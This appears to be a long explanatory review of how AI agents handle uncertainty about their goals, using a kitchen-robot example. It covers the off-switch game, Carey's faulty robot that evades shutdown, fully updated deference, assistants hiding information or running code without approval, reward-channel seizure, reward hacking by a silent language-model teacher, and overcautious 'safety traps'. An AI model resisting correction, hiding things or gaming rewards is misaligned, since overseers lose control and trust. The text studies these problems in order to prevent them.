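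A robot that maximises the probability-weighted average, as Dewey proposes, washes half, because that option averages 0.6 and the other two average 0.5. A robot that maximises the worst case also washes half, because the other two options could each score 0.

A fourth robot imitates its owner but mildly favours actions with better results. Suppose that on evenings like this the owner hides the dishes 50 per cent of the time, washes them all 40 per cent of the time and washes half of them 10 per cent of the time. The robot ranks these actions by their average score and picks at random from the best tenth of the owner's behaviour. Washing half the dishes has the highest average score and makes up that whole tenth, so the robot washes half.

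### Why averaging needs a common scale

Multiplying every score under "clean dishes" by ten changes the averages to 0.5 for hiding, 5 for washing and 3.3 for washing half, so the averaging robot washes everything. As with any change of units, we cannot tell from optimal behaviour whether the original scores or the multiplied ones are right.

A much smaller change in scale would have altered the choice, since washing half has the highest average only if the multiplier is between 2/3 and 1.5. Multiplying one candidate's scores by ten has the same effect on the choice as raising that candidate's probability from 50 to 91 per cent, so whoever sets the units also decides how much weight each candidate gets.

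| Rule | Original scores | "Clean dishes" scores × 10 | "Clean dishes" scores + 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the likeliest | Tie between hiding and washing | Same tie | Same tie |
| Maximise the average | Wash half | Wash | Wash half |
| Maximise the worst case | Wash half | Wash half | Hide |
| Imitate, choosing from the best tenth | Wash half | Wash | Wash half |

Adding a constant to all of one candidate's scores doesn't change which option averaging picks, but it can change which option the worst-case rule picks. If we add 5 to every "clean dishes" score, the lowest score for each option is the one under "clear counters", so the robot hides the dishes.

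Philosophers face the same difficulty when they ask how to act while unsure which moral theory is true. One popular answer is to maximise expected *choice-worthiness*. An action's choice-worthiness is the strength of the reasons for it according to a theory, and the expected value is the average over theories, weighted by their probability. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, by MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, gives the example of halving average wellbeing to quadruple the population. Total utilitarianism favours this because the sum of wellbeing doubles, and average utilitarianism opposes it. To average the two theories, we would need to know how the gain according to one compares in size with the loss according to the other. Some philosophers think such comparisons are never possible.

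### Range and variance normalisation

A *normalisation* rule puts the candidates on a common scale by making some statistical property the same for all of them. Range normalisation gives every candidate's worst option a 0 and its best option a 1:

U′(x) = (U(x) − min U) / (max U − min U)

Variance normalisation gives every candidate the same spread around its mean:

U′(x) = (U(x) − mean U) / (standard deviation of U)

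In the kitchen, both formulas cancel the multiplication by ten, so the averaging robot washes half again.

The main objection to range normalisation is that it depends on only two options, the best and the worst. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli asked why we should equalise the maximum and minimum rather than, say, the mean and the maximum. His alternative has some appeal because, according to the Alignment Forum post *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, the gap between the best and the average option is how much utility an agent wholly ignorant of its utility function would give up to discover it.

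Ignoring everything between the extremes can also leave a candidate with very little influence. Suppose there are 100 options. The first candidate gives half of them 1 and half 0, while the second gives one option 1, one option 0 and the rest something between 0.49 and 0.51. Their ranges are equal, but in most choices between two options the second candidate's scores differ by at most 0.02, so it rarely affects the result. Variance normalisation would make the second candidate's scores count for about seven times as much.

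MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord tentatively favour variance normalisation. They give two formalisations of the idea that every theory should get an "equal say" and ask which normalisation rules follow from reasonable axioms. Variance normalisation follows under both formalisations, while range normalisation follows under only one.

Variance normalisation depends on how we count the options. Suppose the robot could also leave the dishes out for the dog, which scores 0 for clear counters and −0.45 for clean dishes. If we list this fourth option once, variance normalisation still favours washing half. But if we list ten versions of it, one for each spot on the counter, the "clean dishes" scores spread out more than the "clear counters" scores do. The formula then shrinks them further, and the robot hides the dishes, even though nobody would choose any of the ten versions. Range normalisation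 favours washing half however many versions we list.

Designers must also decide which options to normalise over. If they use only the options available tonight, the robot's choices can form a cycle. Suppose three equally likely candidates rank the options as follows.

- Hide, wash, wash half
- Wash, wash half, hide
- Wash half, hide, wash

When only two options are available, either formula makes the gap between them the same size under every candidate, so the choice becomes a vote among the candidates. Hiding beats washing by two to one, washing beats washing half, and washing half beats hiding. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord show that every statistical method that normalises within a single decision can produce such cycles. They prefer to normalise across all the decisions an agent might face, weighted by how likely each one is. A robot would then need to consider all the choices it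 might face in future before it could decide what to do about the dishes.

### A tiny probability of enormous stakes

Suppose the robot gives a one-in-a-million probability to a third candidate, under which hiding the dishes is worth 10 million and everything else is worth 0. This adds 10 to the average for hiding, far more than the other two candidates can contribute together, so the robot hides the dishes because of a candidate it considers almost certainly false. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) discusses this problem under the name *fanaticism*.

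Range normalisation prevents it, because the third candidate can then contribute at most one millionth of a point. But the stakes may really be higher under one candidate than under another. If hiding the dishes would poison a child under the unlikely candidate, range normalisation treats that outcome as no worse than leaving a plate dirty.

The worst-case rule is even more sensitive to unlikely candidates because it ignores probabilities. If an option is terrible under one candidate, the rule can reject that option however improbable the candidate is, so a usable version has to exclude some candidates.

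### Planning for the worst plausible case

*Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, was an early application of worst-case planning to learned goals. They treat the reward function that a designer writes down as evidence about the one the designer really wants. Their model assumes that designers tend to write functions that work well in the environment they have in mind:

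P(written function | true function) ∝ exp(κ × T)

where T is the true reward that a robot following the written function would earn in that environment, and κ describes how reliably the designer chooses well.

In one test, the designer writes a reward function for a map with grass and dirt, and the robot then meets lava. Any value for lava would have led to the same behaviour on the original map, so some of the robot's candidate reward functions give lava a very low value. A robot that plans for the worst case among the candidates goes round the lava. Adding a constant to one candidate can change which plan is best in the worst case, so the researchers had to give the candidates a shared zero point, for example by comparing each plan with behaviour on the original map.

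Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply the same rule to an agent that has to learn how its whole environment works, including where rewards come from. The agent ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they cover more than a fraction β of its belief, such as 95 per cent. It then follows the policy

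π = argmax_π min_ν V(π, ν)

where ν ranges over the models it has kept and V(π, ν) is the discounted reward that model ν predicts for policy π. The cutoff drops the one-in-a-million candidate. The agent also doesn't need to normalise its models, because they all predict the same reward signal, which lies between 0 and 1.

A pessimistic agent rarely explores, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, such as a person, who can act in its place. At each step, the agent randomly draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its beliefs, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It hands over control if the result beats its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. If we treat the kitchen scores as values, the robot's worst case is 0.6. If the mentor it draws would score 1 and the margin is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the robot has a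 20 per cent chance of handing over control. If even its best option has a worst-case value of 0, it always hands over control.

Cohen and Hutter prove that if the true world and the mentor's true policy are among this agent's models, the agent does at least as well as the mentor in the long run, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. They also show that it can do better than the mentor. In a toy example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose heads or tails, although heads earns 1 and tails only 0.5. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

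Their main safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened before and that is simple enough for the agent's models to detect. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the prior probability of the true model. The proof also uses a spoiler model, which agrees with the true one until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The spoiler's prior probability divided by w is c. No observation before E can count against the spoiler, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent always keeps it and avoids E. Goal ambiguity helps the designers here, because they don't have to say which events would be disasters.

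The guarantee can require extreme pessimism. If w is 1 per cent and c is one in a thousand, β must be at least 0.9999999 for a 99 per cent guarantee. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long period first, which would make the true model much more probable before the agent takes over.

The theorem also applies to harmless novelties, such as the first use of a new dish soap. An agent pessimistic enough to avoid all of them would wait for its mentor to try each one. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that a 99 per cent pessimistic agent could still outperform people, because people often miss patterns that their own observations make 99 per cent certain. But they also cite Gaskett's 2003 experiments, in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

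Nobody can run the agent exactly except with very simple models, and the performance results don't show how long the agent needs its mentor. In the interview with Hear This Idea, Cohen praises a more practical design called RAMBO, which trains two neural networks against each other. One learns a policy that earns high reward, and the other learns a model of the world that fits past data but in which that policy earns little.

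Pessimism might also stop an agent from seizing its reward channel. If the agent keeps both the proximal model and a distal model in which the reward is the operators' satisfaction, taking over the channel has a low worst-case value. The agent would not even have a reason to test which model is right. Cohen and Hutter call this argument informal and want more rigour before anyone relies on it.

### Imitating people with a tilt

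Rules that compare candidates don't protect against an omission that every candidate shares. Suppose the robot could throw the dirty dishes in the bin. This clears the counters and leaves no dirty dishes, so it scores 1 under both candidates, and it is the best option whether the robot uses the most likely candidate, the average or the worst case. But losing the dishes does 50 points of harm, which neither candidate includes.

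Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule that limits such harm without anyone having to describe the harm. A *quantiliser* starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how often people take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. The fourth robot at the start of this section is a quantiliser with q = 0.1.

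If the owner bins the dishes on one evening in 10,000, the best tenth of the owner's behaviour now contains those rare evenings as well as the washing of half. The robot therefore bins the dishes with a probability of 0.1 per cent. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, which gives the bound

expected harm from the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the base distribution

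| Robot | Probability of binning the dishes | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Imitates the owner exactly | 0.01% | 0.005 |
| Chooses from the best tenth | 0.1% | 0.05 |
| Maximises the score | 100% | 50 |

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, adds that quantilisation is optimal among strategies that keep the cost this low. It also answers the common objection that an agent aiming for good-enough results might build a maximiser to do its work. If people hardly ever build maximisers, a quantiliser based on their behaviour will hardly ever build one either.

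*When to use quantilization*, a post on LessWrong, works out when quantilizing is better than following the base behaviour. Let k be the most hidden harm that the base behaviour could do on average. A quantiliser that chooses from the best fraction q of actions is then guaranteed a result of its average score minus k/q. In the kitchen, choosing from the best tenth raises the average score from 0.51 to 0.60 and the expected harm by 0.045, so it is worthwhile. If the dishes were worth more than about 100, the robot would do better to imitate its owner.

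These guarantees assume that the effects missing from the score are all harmful. According to the post, if hidden harm had a fixed limit, the robot might as well maximise the score. If people's behaviour also did unlimited good missing from the score, a quantiliser might do less of that good, and only exact imitation would come with a guarantee.

Quantilisers also do badly in repeated decisions, according to MIRI. One reason is that the multipliers compound, so ten successive choices, each from the best tenth, can make a particular sequence of actions up to ten billion times as likely as it was in the base distribution. The method works best when good options are common and bad ones that look good are rare. Everitt and colleagues find that it can protect an agent from corrupt rewards when high-reward states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

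### When the imitation is uncertain

A quantiliser usually has to learn its base distribution, so the bound on harm is relative to a model of people rather than to the people themselves. Cohen explains in the interview with Hear This Idea that this matters because every situation is slightly new, and a good predictive model has to give some probability to any action it cannot rule out, including actions a person would never take.

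Suppose the owner would never bin the dishes, but the robot's model of the owner gives binning a probability of one in a million. A robot that chooses from the best tenth of actions (q = 0.1) would bin the dishes at most once in 100,000 evenings. Cohen had thought that, with an exact model of people, even q = one in a trillion would probably be safe and very useful. With the learned model, a robot using that q would bin the dishes every time, because binning more than fills the top trillionth. Once the model's uncertainty is larger than q, the quantiliser acts as an ordinary maximiser.

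Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, extend this point to the usual way of training language models. Developers train a model to earn reward while limiting its *KL divergence* from a base model that imitates human text:

KL(π‖b) = Σ_a π(a) × log(π(a) / b(a))

where π(a) is the trained model's probability of an output a, and b(a) is the base model's. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the base model gives something a probability of 1 in 22,026, making it certain costs 10 nats. Binning the dishes, at one in a million, would cost about 14.

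If a simple event occurs that has never occurred before, some policy can provably earn nearly the maximum reward with only a modest KL divergence from an ideal imitator of people. This holds however safely the people in the training data behaved. The imitator has never seen what people do after such an event, so it must assign some probability to their doing whatever maximises reward, and training can amplify that probability. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never occurred, which happens extraordinarily slowly.

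In the experiment, a language model played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. When allowed 20 nats of KL divergence from the base model over a whole conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned 0.5 per reply. Most of the divergence came at the start, because the base model readily continued a silence once it had begun. Another language model compared transcripts and rated the untrained teacher above the trained one 89 per cent of the time. The systems were too weak to test the whole theory, but the result supports the claim that training can make a simple, unlikely behaviour the normal one.

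As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it. If even one plausible model gives zero probability to the owner binning dishes, the robot never bins them. When the probabilities add up to less than one, the imitator uses the remaining probability to ask a person for help. The researchers prove that if the true model of the person is among the plausible ones, keeping a system close to this imitator restricts it at least as much as keeping it equally close to the person. But nobody yet knows how to compute the imitator efficiently, and like plain imitation it could limit how far a system surpasses people.

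### Ensembles and distributions of reward models

One possible approximation is an *ensemble*, a set of models trained separately for the same task. Cohen and colleagues think this may be a step in the right direction, but they are reluctant to rely on an ensemble where catastrophes are possible unless there is a strong argument that it covers every important possibility.

Reward models score a language model's answers, but training against a single one can keep raising the score while the answers get worse. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) trained an ensemble of them on the same comparisons from different random starting points. It scored each answer by the ensemble's average, its lowest score, or its average minus a penalty for disagreement. Using the lowest score or the penalty reduced the problem, and nearly eliminated it when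 the system picked the highest-scoring of many answers instead of being trained on the scores.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles worked better when their members had differed since the earliest stage of training, but that language models could still exploit errors all the members shared. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt don't set a zero point, because each member can add a constant to the scores of all those answers. The researchers therefore trained the members to keep their scores centred near zero.

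A single reward model can also predict a distribution of scores for each answer instead of the usual single score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applied this to comparisons in which some people had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An answer that is helpful but harmful gets a wide spread of scores. Ranking answers by the low end of the spread made the reward model less likely to favour harmful answers to prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training.

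## When an uncertain agent asks, defers or accepts being switched off

Uncertainty about its goal can make an agent safer, because it gives the agent a reason to accept correction from a person who knows the goal better. Stuart Russell and his colleagues at Berkeley have built a research programme on this idea. An agent with a fixed goal usually has a reason to resist correction. For example, a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it doesn't care about survival for its own sake, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off.

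### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) reduces the problem to a single decision. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, which in effect disables its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

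Suppose the kitchen robot is considering throwing away a box of chipped crockery. There is a 60 per cent chance that the owner wants the box gone, in which case throwing it away is worth 10, and a 40 per cent chance that the owner treasures it, in which case throwing it away is worth −20.

| Option | If the owner wants it gone (60%) | If the owner treasures it (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
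| Throw it away at once | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Announce the plan and wait | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is best because the owner will stop the robot only when stopping it is an improvement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the person never makes a mistake, waiting is worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero, and

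E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The right-hand side is the value of acting at once or of switching off, whichever is higher. Waiting is strictly better than both whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Good's theorem about free information applies again here, with the person's decision as the information.

The argument works only if the chance of being switched off depends on U. If lightning were equally likely to switch the robot off whether the action was good or bad, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options. A robot that is certain of U also gains nothing by waiting, and if it thinks the person might stop a good action, it does better to disable the switch.

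### How reliable the person has to be

Suppose the owner gives the wrong answer with probability e, whichever candidate is true. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e

The robot should wait as long as e is below 3/7, or about 43 per cent. Otherwise it should switch itself off.

If the robot has learned more about its owner and is 90 per cent sure that the box can go, acting at once is worth 7 and waiting is worth 9 − 11e, so the robot defers only if e is below about 0.18. If it is 99 per cent sure, e has to be below about 0.02. The robot gains less by deferring as it gets to know its owner better. A perfect answer adds 2 to the expected value at 90 per cent but only 0.2 at 99 per cent, so the drawbacks of asking also matter more.

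An agent sometimes shouldn't defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. The car knows what it is supposed to do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

They also consider a person who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the next best option is

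σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(overruled)

The slope is how quickly the person becomes more likely to allow the action as U rises. P(overruled) is the probability that the person goes against the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty, and the second grows with the strength of its opinion.

In simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Designers could add uncertainty so that the robot always defers, but the excess made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from, because a robot with no information about its owner's wishes can't tell which action to propose.

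### Teaching the robot

The off-switch game is a very small assistance game. In larger ones, the person can also choose actions that teach the robot. In their original paper on assistance games, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a person and a robot making office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and only the person knows θ. The person first makes two items. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

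Suppose θ is 0.49. A person who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer that staples are probably worth much more than paperclips and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. In optimal play, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person is doing the task well, so it doesn't account for a person who chooses a slightly worse action to teach the robot.

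*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) shows that this assumption can even leave a person unable to correct a robot. In its example, a person and a robot have stacked one block on another, and each will add one more. The person wants either a "wide" shape, which needs both remaining blocks at the side, or a "tall" shape, which needs one at the side and one on top.

Suppose the person wants the wide shape, but the robot gives it a probability of only b = 0.2. The person puts a block at the side. Someone who wanted the wide shape would certainly do this, while someone who wanted the tall shape would do it half the time, since either order works. The robot's belief in the wide shape therefore rises to

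b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b) = 1/3

The robot still thinks the tall shape is more likely, so it puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the person had put their block on top, the robot would have added one at the side, with the same result. Whenever b starts below one third, the person cannot prevent the mistake.

The remedy is a robot that expects the person to anticipate its reaction. A person who wants the tall shape loses nothing by placing the top block first to signal this, so the robot takes a side block to mean the wide shape. Lazarski and Fisac prove that, if people are rational enough, this robot builds the right shape whatever it initially believed. They did not test this on people. Someone who wanted the tall shape but didn't know the convention might start at the side and get the wide one.

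### When obedience costs value

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at every step and may either follow it or do what it thinks the person really wants. A self-driving car should let its owner take over in the snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch to manual driving by accident.

Milli and colleagues prove that if a robot has a correct model of the person and acts on its average estimate of their preferences, it does at least as well on average as a robot that always obeys. The two do equally well only if the person never gives a bad order. In simulations, the robot obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person. The more mistakes people made, the more the robot eventually gained by disobeying, though it also took longer to learn their preferences.

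This advantage can disappear if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. If the model omits sentimental value, an order to keep the chipped crockery looks like a mistake to the robot. In the simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than a blindly obedient one. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring toward models with too many features rather than too few.

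They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders. For each one, it finds the reward function that makes that order most probable and checks whether it would have chosen the same action under that function. With a rich enough model, almost any single order passes this check. If many orders fail, the model is probably missing something, and the robot goes on obeying. In simulations, the test improved the results of robots with missing features and didn't worsen the results of the others in the long run.

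An assistant that can override instructions to prevent harm can also be too cautious. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig, 2026) describes a "safety trap", in which such an assistant avoids harm indefinitely but never achieves what the person wanted.

### When every candidate is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) uses a simple programming error to show that a robot can be uncertain about its goal and still ignore every order. CIRL, short for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games. In the example, a risky action is worth 2 if a parameter θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. A safe action is always worth 1. The person knows θ, but the robot considers both values equally likely. In 10 per cent of cases, the programmers make a sign error, so the robot believes that the risky action is worth 54 when θ is 1.

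The faulty robot is still unsure about θ, but it thinks the risky action is better either way. It therefore treats an order to take the safe action, or to shut down, as a mistake by the person. The robot's error coincides with θ = 1 in 5 per cent of cases, which contributes −50 × 0.05 = −2.5 to the expected value. The other cases are worth at most 2 each, so they add at most 1.9, and the total is negative whatever the person does.

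Hard-wiring the robot to obey the off switch raises the expected value to 0.9. The person orders the safe action and switches the robot off if it heads for the risky one. But the faulty version will take a route that avoids the switch if one is available.

Carey considers rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown. If the reward is large, even the correct robot shuts itself down and accomplishes nothing. If the reward equals what the robot would otherwise have expected to receive, the result depends on trivial details. The faulty robot avoids the switch if doing so brings a slight net gain, but leaves it alone if doing so brings a slight net loss.

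The test that Milli and colleagues propose can also miss an error. Suppose the robot records a good action and a bad one as the same action. It will predict the person's orders perfectly, pass the test, and then perform the bad action every time.

The 10 per cent is invented, and Carey doesn't claim that such errors are common. Carey argues that an off switch is for cases where something else has gone wrong, so it shouldn't depend on the reward function, the prior and the list of actions all being right. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, in a robot with no incentive to remove it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also moves away from relying on uncertainty. It proves that no single reward function can meet all of a standard set of requirements for accepting correction across a broad class of problems, and proposes separate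 objectives in which safety always takes priority over the task.

### Fully updated deference

Even a robot considering the right candidate goals might prefer to find out for itself which one is correct. In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if there were another source, the robot might disable its off switch, learn what it needed and then decide.

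Suppose the kitchen robot could find out about the crockery by reading its owner's old letters. Reading them is worth 6 − c, where c is the value lost by doing so, while waiting for the owner's answer is worth 6 − 14e, where e is the probability that the owner is wrong. If the owner is wrong 10 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 4.6. The robot will therefore prefer the letters if c is less than 1.4, and it will then have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off before it has finished reading.

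Yudkowsky calls the general difficulty the problem of fully updated deference. The article *updated deference* describes an AI that considers three very different utility functions and believes that people know which is right. If it had to decide now, it might let people switch it off, because they would go on to pursue the right goal and it could only guess. This could be its best choice even if people were much less capable. But it would do better to watch people until it had learned everything it could, and then pursue the goal itself. If it foresees this, it has a reason to resist being switched off today.

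Preventing the AI from learning doesn't solve the problem. If it believes that people's behaviour reveals nothing about the right goal, it has little reason to expect them to pursue that goal well. People might do something that is fairly good under every candidate goal, but a more capable AI could probably find something better under all of them. If no evidence could reduce its uncertainty, the AI would maximise the average of its candidate goals, which is in effect a fixed goal. It would also resist changes to its rule for learning goals, just as an agent with a fixed goal resists changes to that goal.

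This matters only if the AI ends up with the wrong goal. The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes such an AI, which wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. (CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded.) While the AI is uncertain about the colour, it has a reason to consult people. Once they say "red", it has nothing more to learn from them, and it resists every attempt to stop it from making red paperclips.

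Russell replies in the same post that an AI could be certain of something so wrong only if its designers had given every other goal a probability of zero. With a broad prior, it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. Since observing is also an action, the AI has a reason to announce it first unless it is sure that observing is harmless. Russell adds that a small error might not matter. An AI with a slightly wrong goal that secured 99.9 per cent of the possible value would probably serve people much better than their own unaided efforts.

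Yudkowsky answers that an AI can stop asking before it is certain. It stops once the drawbacks of getting more information outweigh the benefits, and it can foresee that point long before it arrives. He expects that under any learning rule anyone can now write down, the AI's average goal would by then be so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about. A perfect rule would produce an AI that needed no correction, but if the rule contained a mistake, the AI wouldn't let anyone fix it.

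The two sides mainly disagree about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that no evidence would correct. Carey's sign error is a constructed example, and false assumptions about how people make mistakes can have the same effect. Yudkowsky's claim about every rule anyone can write down and Russell's confidence that a broad enough prior is achievable are both unproven judgements. Whichever is right, the AI's incentive to defer lasts only while people know something useful that it can't learn more easily another way.

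### When each side sees only part of the situation

The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything relevant. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues drop this assumption and find that an assistant may avoid shutdown even if it shares the person's goal exactly and the person makes no reasoning errors.

In the smallest example, a person asks an assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code it has written is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values.

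| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the person has to decide without knowing the type of code. Running the code gives an average result of −1 on version 1.0, so they refuse, and 2 on version 2.0, so they agree. The overall average is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The assistant does best by running legacy code at once and waiting only with modern code. The person can then infer that any code they are asked about is modern, and they approve it only on version 2.0. This raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, although the person can no longer stop legacy code from failing on version 2.0.

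Always deferring to the person is an optimal policy if the person knows everything the assistant knows, or if the assistant can pass all of it on. But giving the person more, but not all, of the missing information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always defers if the person can see only the first digit of the version number. If the person can see the full number, the best plan is for the assistant to run one type of code without asking, and the average result rises from 1 to 1.33.

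Garber and colleagues prove that limited communication can have the same effect. In an example with invented numbers, there are three types of code and three versions, and all nine combinations are equally likely.

| | Code A | Code B | Code C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 10 | −4 | 2 |
| Version 2 | −4 | 10 | 2 |
| Version 3 | −10 | −10 | −1 |

If the assistant can't send messages, it should always wait, and the person should approve on versions 1 and 2. The values of the approved combinations add up to 16. If the assistant can send one of two messages, it should use them to identify code A and code B, and run code C without asking. The person then approves A only on version 1 and B only on version 2, and the total rises to 23. With three messages, the assistant can identify every code, so it should always wait, and the total is 24.

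By definition, the person gets the best possible score when the assistant plays optimally. Garber and colleagues argue that this behavior may still be a concern because the score may not include everything people care about. If it doesn't, designers might accept a lower score in return for more control. Their model has a single round and assumes that asking carries no penalty, and they leave open how often such examples arise in practice.

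### Why a helpful assistant may hide things

An assistant that shares a person's goal may also limit what the person can see. Emmons and colleagues identify three reasons why this can help the person.

An assistant may hide information because it has no other way to pass on what it knows. In one example, a person asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, a software package for graphics processors, and will install one of them. Only the assistant knows which versions are compatible with the person's other software. If it can't send a message, its best action is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. Each deletion hides a fact, but a person who knows the assistant's policy learns more from the shortened list than from the full one. If explaining the problem had no downside and the person was sure to understand, the assistant would never need to hide anything.

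An assistant can also learn what a person wants by hiding information from them. Suppose a person is choosing between two computers with ordinary processors, and the assistant will later have to choose, on the person's behalf, between an ordinary computer and one built around a graphics processor. The assistant can't learn from the present choice which kind the person prefers, but it can if it makes one of the two computers look like a graphics machine. It has an incentive to do this only if it will face many such decisions and asking every time would be a nuisance. The incentive disappears if the person can simply state the preference.

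The third reason is that people make mistakes. Suppose a person must choose between two settings for a command. The wrong one is worth 0 and the right one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The full manual gives the right setting and its value, while a short summary gives only the right setting. The person's choices follow the usual model of noise, with the noise level λ set to 1. After reading the summary, they expect the right setting to be worth 4 and choose it 98 per cent of the time, for an average of 3.93. After reading the manual, they choose wrongly more often when only 1 is at stake, and the average is 3.86. The summary is slightly better, although this depends on the assumed pattern of mistakes.

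Emmons and colleagues also simulated a person choosing among five products, with an assistant that could hide some of them. Each product's value was the sum of two numbers. The person could see one, and the assistant could sometimes see the other. When the assistant knew nothing that the person didn't, hiding products only made the result worse. The more the assistant knew, the more hiding products helped. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, which left the person no choice.

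In all these cases, the assistant has the right goal or is trying to learn it. An assistant with the wrong goal could shorten the same list for its own purposes, and the person might not be able to tell the difference. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants should disclose when they hide something and let the user override it.

### Assistance games in practice

Finding the best strategy in an assistance game is usually far too slow, because the robot has to plan over everything it might come to believe. Most earlier systems handled about ten possible goals or fewer, in small grid worlds. *AssistanceZero* handled about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals in the video game Minecraft, where an assistant helps a person build a structure without having seen the plan. It looks ahead using a neural network that predicts the person's actions and the rewards. It outperformed assistants trained by imitation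 or by standard reinforcement learning, and people needed fewer actions to finish their buildings with its help. The experiments measured how much work the assistant saved, but did not test whether it would accept being switched off.

*AssistanceZero* simplifies the problem by assuming that a person's actions depend only on their goal and the current state of the game. Lazarski and Fisac's method models a person who also adapts to the robot's beliefs, and its running time grows only in proportion to the number of goals and the numbers of actions available to each side. But it works only when every goal has its own signal that the person can give without penalty, and so far they have demonstrated it on just two shapes.

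The learning algorithms of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues allow the person's goal to change from round to round, while the person and the agent both learn how to act. The guarantee compares their total reward with a fixed fraction of what the best pair of policies, chosen in hindsight, would have earned. It applies when the person also follows the algorithm, which real users may not do.

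## What trained systems do when their goal is ambiguous

The kitchen robot represents its uncertainty about its goal by giving each candidate a probability, so it can work out whether to ask its owner. Most trained systems don't do this. Training adjusts a neural network until it earns a high reward, and when several goals would earn the same reward, the finished network may act on just one of them. The developers may not know which one, and the agent doesn't represent any uncertainty that would lead it to ask.

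Experiments on such systems can show which goals training favours, but they are weaker evidence about how an agent would choose between goals it was still considering.

### A coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. Only the coin earned reward, but "get the coin" and "go right" were equally good ways of earning it. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

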